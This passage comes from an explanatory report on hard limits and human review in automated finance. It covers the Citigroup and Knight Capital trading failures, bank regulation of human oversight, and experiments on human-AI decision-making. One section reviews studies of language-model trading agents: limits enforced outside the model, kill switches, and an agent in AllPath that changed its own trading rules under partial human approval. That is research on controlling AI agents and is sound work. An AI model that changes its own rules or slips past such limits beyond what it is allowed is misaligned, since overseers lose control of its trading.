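| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the execution system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended by other automatic controls after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

By the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. The total would have been far larger if the algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

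The trader found the mistake by chance, while checking a different screen at 09:07. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, and was calling other trading desks to find out why the market had fallen. A third team, whose software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, emailed that desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation.

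The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

### Why the hard blocks stopped only part of the order

The hard blocks that worked applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a basket of 349 stocks could total almost $700 billion without exceeding the dollar limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA concludes that the same control in London would have prevented the incident.

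Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London 11 days later. It also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, but that change alone would not have been enough, because the 291 orders that passed the old limits could still have totalled up to $73 billion at $250 million each.

Even the $4 billion limit blocks only very large mistakes. If a trader types one zero too many and turns $58 million into $580 million, the basket stays under the hard limit and triggers only a soft block.

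Soft blocks depend on traders paying attention, and Citigroup's traders had learned to expect false alarms. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a similar pop-up and sent an order with the wrong price limits. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors reported that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders were overriding soft blocks appropriately.

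A hard limit can also become ineffective if staff change it. Over 14 months starting in early 2020, equity derivatives traders changed a size limit in their quoting system about 985 times without the required approval. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 incident. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5%.

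### Knight Capital: limits that stopped nothing

At Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, the error came from the software, and people had to stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to one server.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled that check, and nobody had retested the function. On 1 August, the new type of customer order activated it.

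The server kept trading for 45 minutes and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million and also paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. If the positions built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

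Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

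Citigroup's hard blocks worked within seconds, even though the person in charge had made the mistake and did not know it. Knight's staff knew that something was wrong but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. An automatic limit on the total position would have stopped Knight's trading before anyone understood the cause.

### The cost of a hard limit

A hard limit also blocks legitimate orders. In May 2018, a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank to Citigroup, which meant buying and selling the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff split the purchase in two, but only the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They did not notice until afterwards that the exchange had rejected the sale. The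 unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and when the price fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The limit was only one cause, since Citigroup's software should have divided the orders beforehand. The firm later added that feature. But it may now split an order that is too large by mistake into pieces small enough to pass the exchange's limit, so Citigroup needs its own limit on the total.

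A lower limit catches more mistakes but blocks more genuine orders. Suppose a desk sends 10,000 genuine baskets a year and ten mistaken ones: five of $300 million, four of $2 billion and one of $50 billion. A mistaken basket that gets through costs 0.1% of its size, and blocking a genuine one costs $10,000 in delay.

| Hard limit | Genuine baskets blocked | Mistakes missed | Cost of false blocks | Cost of missed mistakes | Total cost |
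|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | $0 | $59.5m | $59.5m |
| $4bn | 2 | 9 | $0.02m | $9.5m | $9.5m |
| $1bn | 50 | 5 | $0.5m | $1.5m | $2.0m |
| $100m | 1,000 | 0 | $10.0m | $0 | $10.0m |

The $4 billion limit saves $50 million a year by catching one mistake, and it blocks only two genuine baskets. Lowering it to $1 billion is still worthwhile, but at $100 million, blocking genuine baskets costs more than the mistakes the limit prevents.

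The best limit depends on how quickly the desk can release a genuine basket. If a second person could check and release one for $1,000, the $100 million limit would become the cheapest, at $1.0 million a year compared with $1.55 million for the $1 billion limit. This assumes the second person never releases a mistaken basket.

The same figures show why people dismiss warnings. At $100 million, only 10 of the 1,010 alerts concern a mistake, so a trader who dismisses every one is right 99% of the time. At $4 billion, one alert in three concerns a mistake. A desk can set a soft block at the lower level and a hard block at the higher one. Citigroup's London desk had only the soft block for whole baskets.

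A limit on order size may do nothing useful for years before it prevents a very large loss. A trading desk can count the valid orders the limit blocks, but it has few large mistakes from which to estimate the limit's benefit. Limits on portfolio weights are easier to test because they affect every portfolio an investor builds.

### Trading agents built on language models

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 systems that use language models to trade options. Three require a person to approve every order, while 17 can trade without any mandatory human step. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before an order goes out. Wang and Saxena chose nine of the systems to illustrate particular designs, so these counts don't show how common each design is among all such systems.

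A limit outside the model is a hard limit in the sense used here, because the model can't override it. An instruction in its prompt to keep orders small is closer to a soft block. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) argue that trading agents need hard position limits and a kill switch that halts all orders, both outside the model's reasoning. They find that researchers often mention such controls but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce them. They also recommend that studies report how often each control is triggered by mistake, which a firm would need to know to set its limits.

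*TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests automatic controls on two Claude models that trade in a simulated market. The models decide once a minute for 12 minutes, and when a control rejects an order, they learn why and can adapt. One control rejects any order that would trade against another order from the same account, and it rejected 16 orders from one of the models. The experiment measures how much the controls reduce the models' performance on trading tasks, but it does not include human approval.

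A firm could also require a person to approve an agent's largest orders. The closest evidence comes from *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026), which ran an agent for seven and a half weeks on an account with simulated money. The human operator reviewed 12 stock orders, approved 11 and rejected one. Each trading strategy's rules, not the order's size, determined which orders needed approval.

The agent also proposed changes to its own trading rules. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each change. He rejected two of six, both because he expected share prices to fall back. Decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days. Such delays may be acceptable for a change of strategy, but a trader hedging a client's order can't wait hours for approval.

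For the next five weeks, the agent's changes took effect automatically within about two minutes if they passed checks by ordinary software. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days. Zhang does not report the account's returns or claim that either arrangement was safer. The operator was also an author of the study, so another reviewer might have behaved differently.

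Neither Zhang nor *TradeGauntlet* measures whether human approval of large orders prevents losses, and the two trading incidents give reason to doubt that it would be enough. Citigroup's trader had to confirm an order for $196 billion and confirmed it. A second person might have caught the mistake, but only if the screen displayed the right figure. Zhang's operator had a similar problem. For days, every page displayed four strategies as normal while they were unmonitored and their automatic loss limits were switched off.

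Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a rule requiring approval for large orders would probably not have applied to any of them. An agent could also build a large position from small orders, so a firm would have to apply the approval rule to the total position and stop the agent automatically until someone responded.

Researchers could test this in a simulated market by inserting oversized orders among an agent's genuine ones. They could randomly assign orders above a threshold to go ahead, be blocked by a hard limit or wait for a person's approval. They would have to count the mistakes stopped, the genuine orders refused and the money lost while orders waited. The test would also have to run long enough for reviewers to get used to approving orders, since most of the ones they saw would be genuine.

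## What bank regulators require of human review

Citigroup's trader was formally a human in the loop, because the last of the order went ahead only after the trader clicked "OK". That click would have satisfied any rule that required only a person's approval of large orders. Regulators in the US and the EU now expect more from a reviewer, for different reasons. US supervisors want banks to manage the risks of their own systems. EU law also gives borrowers rights, including the right to have a person reconsider a refusal.

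### Overrides drop out of the main US guidance

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on banks' models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers scorecards and boosted trees but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself.

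Bank regulators want experts to examine each model throughout its life, a practice they call "effective challenge". The experts need relevant skill, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Unlike underwriters, who review individual loans, they review the model.

The agencies also accept expert adjustments. If a model no longer performs as expected, a bank may add an overlay, like the extra $5 million for hotel loans in the earlier example, or rebuild the model. If a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies advise comparing its output with later outcomes to see how good the judgment was.

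In SR 11-7 (FDIC copy, 2024), regulators told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and to "track and analyze override performance". They took frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed revision. SR 26-2 contains no passage on overrides of individual decisions.

A lender can easily track the results of low-side overrides, which approve people the model would refuse. Suppose the cutoff is a 17% risk of default, and underwriters approve 200 applicants above that cutoff, with an average predicted risk of 22%. If the predictions are accurate, 44 will default. At the earlier prices of $200 earned on a repaid loan and $1,000 lost on a default, the overrides would lose $12,800. If only 24 default, the underwriters had information the model lacked, and their overrides earn $11,200. The lender can't run this check on high-side overrides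 because it never lends to those applicants.

The 2011 text covered only overrides that reveal a weak model. When overrides consistently make decisions worse, the bank may need to restrict its staff instead, as the Zhejiang lender might have done with officers who were behind on their approval targets.

Some other regulators require this tracking. Bahrain's central bank rulebook requires banks to name who may approve overrides of a model's credit ratings and to track the results separately. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation has a similar rule for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. In the US, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the documents that the new guidance replaces, including 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The list does not include the OCC's handbook on instalment lending, which defines low-side and high-side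 overrides.

Supervisors won't criticize a US bank solely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

### When an approval counts as oversight

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for the kinds of AI that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as support for examiners who evaluate banks' everyday use of these systems. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) traces the term to an executive order that changed the wording federal agencies use.

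The OCC sorts uses of AI into four tiers by how much harm a failure could cause. The table is based on the summary in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or money | Instant credit decisions, autonomous payments, access to markets |
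| 2, high | Acts directly while a person monitors it, or strongly influences a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from staff |

The tiers depend on what a system can do rather than how advanced it is. Legal 500 quotes an example in which a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Citigroup's selling algorithm would fit the first description, since it only followed a fixed schedule.

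AI-assisted underwriting is in tier 2, although tier 3 covers systems whose output a person must approve. The OCC seems to give weight to how strongly the AI influences the decision, so a lender can't assume that adding an officer's signature will move its system down a tier. But the tiers are only illustrations, and examiners can depart from them.

According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action. This is the most useful part for designers because they can use it to test whether a reviewer can do the job. Citigroup's trader had the authority to stop the order but got unclear warnings, and Knight's staff did not know what had gone wrong.

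Capacity is the easiest condition to check in advance. An officer who spends half an hour on each application, as at the Zhejiang lender, can review 16 in an eight-hour day. An officer expected to clear 400 in that time has 72 seconds for each. The National Law Review article warns that high-volume approvals may make oversight less effective, and Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's phrase "a nominal click" to describe the result.

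The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners also have limited power to make a bank improve a weak review process. Their usual tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to correct. According to Crowell & Moring, under standards in effect since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. They could not issue one merely because a reviewer approves everything without reading it.

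The two US documents leave a gap. The reviewer test was written for underwriters who review recommendations from a language model. Underwriters who review recommendations from a boosted tree fall under the April guidance, which doesn't describe what an underwriter needs. Yet both groups do much the same job, and most of the lending evidence so far concerns older models such as boosted trees.

### A European borrower's right to a person

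Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law permits it with suitable safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let customers obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

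Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the system recommends. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write that the article has led firms to include people as a formality. EU data-protection authorities had tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

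In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, SCHUFA would have had no duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lender could not have explained a score whose calculation it did not know.

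Züger and colleagues read the judgment to mean that a decision still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. The court's reasoning supports that reading, but the case concerned a credit bureau's score, not a bank employee approving the recommendation of the bank's own model. The court also set no threshold for "strongly". An agreement rate can't show whether an officer merely accepts recommendations, because one who follows 98% of them may be careless or may have an excellent model.

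EU countries had to apply the revised consumer credit directive, Directive 2023/2225, from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 that are not secured on a home. If a creditworthiness assessment merely "involves" automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These newer rights apply even if an employee signed the refusal, so the nurse in the earlier example could use them to explain her change of job.

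In case C-203/22 (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that to explain a decision properly, a firm must describe its procedure so that people can understand which of their data it used and how, as Züger and colleagues note. The court added that a complex formula is not enough, but that telling a person how different data would have changed the result might be. Monotonicity constraints would help a lender give sensible explanations of this kind.

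The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under Article 26, the lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

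### What reviewers in German banks describe

Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 people about consumer lending in Germany. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included staff from SCHUFA and the financial regulator. The banks' systems combine their own data with an outside credit score and show the result as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should refuse it. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who considers further facts and can decide largely independently of the system.

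Under Article 22, the yellow cases are the safest for a bank because the analyst actually makes the decision. The red cases are more doubtful because, if the adviser simply passes on the refusal, the decision probably counts as automated, at least on Züger and colleagues' reading of the SCHUFA judgment.

Some of the most valuable reviews considered facts that the traffic-light system did not capture. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled an employee who manually arranged a home loan for parents on leave from work. In such cases the data were correct, but the form had no field for the fact that mattered. One banking expert described online forms that had no free-text box either, so an applicant without an adviser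 could not have explained their situation.

Staff used the same freedom to refuse people. The adviser who described the severance case also complained that colleagues rejected customers from an entire industry because the bank had once had a default there. A researcher heard a bank's representative say that the bank would refuse a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good. Article 22 offers the applicant little help in that case because a person has clearly made the decision. The applicant could at least demand an explanation and a review under the consumer credit directive.

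Many staff misunderstood the system they were supposed to check. Managers said it followed rules that people had written, but employees who worked closely with it called it AI, and some greatly overestimated what it could do. An employee who thinks the system has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to overrule it, even if it has only applied a rule about income.

The distinction also affects which laws apply. The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and the US guidance of April 2026 excludes similar software. The Act's oversight duties may therefore not apply to a German bank's traffic light, but they may apply to the statistical credit score it uses. The GDPR and the consumer credit directive apply either way, because they refer to automated processing of personal data rather than AI.

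These accounts show that reviewers in German banks can have real power, but not how well they use it. Züger and colleagues had no data on whether the loans were repaid, and people tend to remember the exceptions that make their judgment look good.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that rules of this kind work. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that staff keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

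Green argues from research showing that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow some of its bad advice and overrule some of its good advice, and explanations don't reliably help. In an earlier experiment on bail and loans, Green and Yiling Chen found that participants could not tell how accurate the model's predictions or their own were. Green concludes that a policy that relies on such people fails. It also makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets its makers and the managers who chose it blame the employee who approved the result.

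One reply is that the rules can specify what a reviewer needs, as the AI Act and the OCC's framework do. The trade-credit and loan-evaluation experiments give this some support, because reviewers did better when they had private information or could see the model's reasons. Green and Chen's experiments used members of the public, who had neither a lender's training nor private information.

Green thinks policies that demand meaningful oversight assume that reviewers can provide it, which nobody has demonstrated. A competent reviewer with authority and time can still make decisions worse. Suppose a lender tests its officers on 100 old files, 20 of which the model got wrong. The officers correct 12 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly reverse 8 of the 80 correct decisions. The number of correct decisions rises from 80 to 84, which seems to justify the officers' authority to override the model.

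In daily work, however, the model might be wrong on only 20 of 1,000 applications. If the officers still corrected 60% of its mistakes and wrongly reversed 10% of its correct decisions, they would correct 12 mistakes but introduce 98 new ones.

| | Model's mistakes | Corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 100 files | 20 | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 1,000 ordinary applications | 20 | 12 | 98 | −86 |

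Real officers would probably overrule a model less often if they knew it was usually right. Even so, a lender should test officers on files with a realistic share of model mistakes, or send them only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, as the German banks try to do with the yellow light.

Green proposes that a government agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A bank could provide this evidence with a trial like the ones described earlier. Public approval suits a court or a welfare office better than a private lender, but a bank supervisor could examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

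### Three purposes of review

Human review may be intended to prevent mistakes, to make someone accountable for the decision, or to give the borrower a person to dispute it with. Review can serve this last purpose, called contestability, without making lending more accurate. The table groups the main requirements by purpose.

| Source | Accuracy | Accountability | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
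| US guidance, April 2026 | Compare forecasts with outcomes | Clear roles, independent challenge | None |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Test and monitor systems | Named owners, capable reviewers | Outputs clear enough to explain refusals |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | None | Human intervention, own view, challenge |
| Consumer credit directive | Use relevant and accurate data on income and spending | None | Explanation, own view, review |
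| AI Act | Suitable accuracy, with the measures disclosed | Competent overseers with authority, records | Explanation of the system's role |

The accuracy requirements in the table mostly concern the model or its data. None of them requires a lender to show that its reviewers improve on the model's decisions, so a lender could comply with every rule in the table even if its underwriters made its decisions less accurate. The US agencies came closest to such a requirement when they advised banks to track overrides, but they dropped that advice from their main guidance in April.

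A reviewer can also be accountable for decisions they do not control. An officer with 72 seconds per file can sign each decision, and the bank can then name that officer to a regulator or a court. Züger and colleagues argue that people in this position should not be liable unless they have the means to influence the outcome. Even if the OCC's reviewer test and Article 26 of the AI Act do not improve accuracy, they are useful because they make it harder for a bank to blame someone who could not have prevented the mistake.

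US and EU borrowers differ most in their ability to contest a decision. US federal law requires a lender to give reasons for a refusal but does not generally entitle the applicant to have a person review it. Upstart can therefore automate most of its loans without keeping staff available to reconsider refusals. An EU lender with the same model would need such staff, with the authority to reverse the result.

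This right mainly affects the accuracy of refusals, since hardly anyone contests an approval. Suppose 100 refused applicants ask for a review and the lender reverses 30 of the refusals. At the earlier prices, the reversals break even if five of the 30 default, before counting the reviewers' pay. If eight default, the lender loses $3,600, but some of the other 22 may have got a loan only because they could correct a false record or explain a severance payment. The lender would also learn how well 30 people its model had refused repaid their loans. It could not assume that other refused applicants would have done as well, because people who ask for a review and persuade a reviewer probably have better explanations than those who don't.

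## Measuring accuracy, control and transparency together

Regulators rarely require a lender to prove that its reviewers or rules improve decisions, so a lender that wants to know has to test this itself. It can compare its constrained system with the model alone or with staff alone, and the system can perform better than one but worse than the other.

### Better than a person, worse than the model

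*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that tested people on several tasks with and without AI advice. The AI was equally accurate on the two tasks below.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

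In the hotel review task, the AI's advice made people more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. A firm that compared the result only with its unaided staff would miss this. In the bird task, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

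Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were the stronger side, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger.

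Newer systems have not closed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone now use AI agents to find new papers and extract their results. *AutoAnalysis*, their October 2026 update, covers 420 papers about generative AI. People working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. The update leaves out simple predictive models, so their 2024 analysis applies more closely to credit scoring.

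"The better of the two" is also a slightly unfair baseline because researchers pick the winner after seeing the results, and when the two are close, the winner depends partly on luck. A lender can avoid this by choosing its baseline before the trial starts.

### Random assignment

A lender can randomise access to a model's advice even where the law requires a person to decide. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial that used this design in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

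When the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, they agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, up from 69.9%, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Following the algorithm every time would have produced more mistakes, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A bank that measured success by how often its staff agree with a model would have wrongly counted this trial as a success.

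In a lending trial, an officer who sees the model's score on only some files may learn from it and judge the other files differently too, which makes the two groups look more alike. The lender can avoid this by assigning each officer, rather than each file, to one group, but then it needs many officers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 5% to 4%, it needs about 6,700 loans in each group, and more if it assigns by officer.

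### Running the unused system in parallel

A lender can compare two systems more cheaply by having the unused one score every application without acting on its scores. Suppose the lender uses a model with expert rules and runs the same model without the rules in the background. If the two agree on 9,400 of 10,000 applications, the rules change the decision on only the other 600.

The lender approves 350 of these applications that the unconstrained model would have refused, and 42 default. Using the earlier figures of $200 earned on a repaid loan and $1,000 lost on a default, the 350 loans earn $19,600. The lender refuses the other 250, which the unconstrained model would have approved, so it never sees whether they would have been repaid. To estimate what they would have earned, it can approve 50 of them at random. If 4 default, those 50 loans earn $5,200, which gives an estimated $26,000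 for all 250.

On these figures, the rules cost the lender $6,400. But one more default among the 50 would lower the $26,000 to $20,000 and almost eliminate the difference. The lender should therefore fund more than 50 before it drops the rules.

Parallel running is less reliable for trading because the unused system's orders never reach the market and can't move prices. The test may therefore understate the cost of a large sale.

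### What an override is worth

The share of overrides that turn out right is a poor guide to their value. Suppose a reviewer overrides a model 100 times, gaining $500 on each of 60 loans and losing $900 on each of the other 40. The gains total $30,000 and the losses $36,000, so her overrides cost the firm $6,000 even though most were right. The first estimates from the Zhejiang lender had the same pattern, with officers raising profit on 52% of loans but lowering it on average.

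If p is the share of correct overrides, G the gain from a correct one and L the loss from a wrong one, she breaks even when

p × G = (1 − p) × L, or p = L / (G + L).

The break-even share here is 900 / 1,400, or about 64%. If she reads five files at $10 each for every override, her time adds $50 per override and raises the break-even share to 950 / 1,400, or about 68%.

The firm can't yet conclude that she is doing harm. With only 100 overrides, a success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%. A log of her reasons might tell it more:

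| Reason she recorded | Overrides | Correct | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A documented fact that the model lacked | 40 | 31 | +$7,400 |
| Her general impression of the applicant | 60 | 29 | −$13,400 |

If the pattern continues, the firm should keep the first kind of override and stop the second. The reviewer has to record each reason before anyone knows the outcome. Managers should also check the documents, because staff will soon learn which reason gets an override accepted. The log should include files she reviewed without overriding the model, since failing to correct a model error is also a mistake.

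Such logs may show few useful overrides. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites evidence that most lender overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. The dollar calculation is also limited to overrides whose outcomes the lender sees, because of the selective labels problem.

### Dividing cases among too few reviewers

Once a firm knows which cases benefit from human review, it can send those to its reviewers, but they may not have time for all of them. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) propose DeCCaF, a method for a team that investigates possible fraud. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. Another uses past decisions to estimate each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. Both give more weight to expensive mistakes. Software then assigns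 a batch of cases at once, within each analyst's workload limit.

Suppose two analysts each have time for one case, and these are their chances of getting it right:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If Ana, the better analyst, takes case 1 and Ben takes case 2, they make an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80. A method that assigns cases one at a time can miss the better assignment.

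Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier each took a roughly equal share. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs of error, DeCCaF lowered the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. From their detailed results, this appears to be the reduction relative to a rival method that assigns cases one at a time. Relative to random assignment, the reduction averaged about 13%.

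Assigning flagged cases at random to the same team already cost about 15% less than leaving them all to the classifier. That saving depends on how skilled the researchers made the simulated analysts, so it doesn't show that real analysts would be worth their pay. In one scenario, where DeCCaF's estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than chance, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, too few to show that it was better.

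A real bank would also have poorer data, because it seldom finds out whether the applications it rejected were fraudulent. The synthetic records show this for every application.

Alves and colleagues suggest continuing to assign some cases at random. Otherwise the best analysts may get the hardest cases and appear to perform worse than their colleagues. Randomly assigned cases allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's skills have changed.

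### What explainable models cost

A lender can test how a constraint performs in a crisis by fitting its model with and without the constraint to data from before a past shock, then comparing the two versions on data from the period that followed. The constraint must also have been written before the shock, because an expert writing one for 2020 today already knows that defaults fell. Reviewers asked to redo past decisions would also know what happened, so this test suits written rules better than overrides.

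*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) cites a comparison of credit models as evidence that explainable models need not sacrifice much performance. In that comparison, researchers used a large trade credit insurer's records on European companies with assets above €1 million. They trained 12 types of model mainly on data from 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 to 2022, so the comparison spans the pandemic.

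The black-box models included XGBoost and a neural network. The explainable ones included logistic regression and two newer models that give each input its own curve and add up the results, so staff can plot how each input affects the predicted risk. The researchers then simulated lending €100 to every company that a model rated safe enough.

The best black box earned 15 to 20 basis points (0.15 to 0.20 percentage points) a year more than the best explainable model, or €1.5 million to €2 million a year on a €1 billion portfolio. The difference came from the neural network; the newer explainable models did at least as well as the boosted trees. Requiring the effects of 10 of the 35 inputs to follow directions set by expert judgment reduced neither AUC nor returns, which fits Koklev's finding that monotonicity constraints reduce performance only slightly on large datasets.

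XGBoost had the highest AUC in all three years, while the neural network earned the highest return with one of the lowest AUCs. The researchers did not investigate why. This may be partly because AUC also reflects companies that never get loans, as in the earlier example of ten applicants.

Pricing may matter even more. In the simulation, each company's interest rate included the model's forecast of its risk plus a 0.5% margin. Suppose two models approve the same 1,000 companies, of which 10 default. One predicts a 1% risk for each company, and the other predicts 2%. The lender loses about €48 on each default.

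| | Predicts 1% | Predicts 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Earned on each repaid loan | €1.50 | €2.50 |
| Total profit on €100,000 | about €1,010 | about €2,000 |

The second model earns twice as much by exaggerating the risk, because the simulation assumes every company accepts the price. In reality, many would borrow elsewhere. The simulation's cap on the risk premium for each rating grade limits this effect but may not remove it. The 15 to 20 basis points could therefore partly reflect the prices the models set rather than how well they chose borrowers.

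### Minimum standards or a sliding trade-off?

Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals, mostly at European institutions, who ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, then explained their order. They did not describe a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability, in which a firm should accept any loss of accuracy in return for a large enough gain in explainability.

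The practitioners generally treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. One consultant said that a system without explainability would not get approval. If a system met those conditions, colleagues' willingness to use it depended on how easily they could understand it. One developer showed a business team charts of how much each input contributed to a credit score, but the team could not follow them. He had to translate the charts into descriptions of simple patterns.

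However, Evite and colleagues also report a willingness among interviewees to trade some accuracy for a model that people can explain. Both accounts can be right if firms set minimum standards first and then make trade-offs among the models that meet them.

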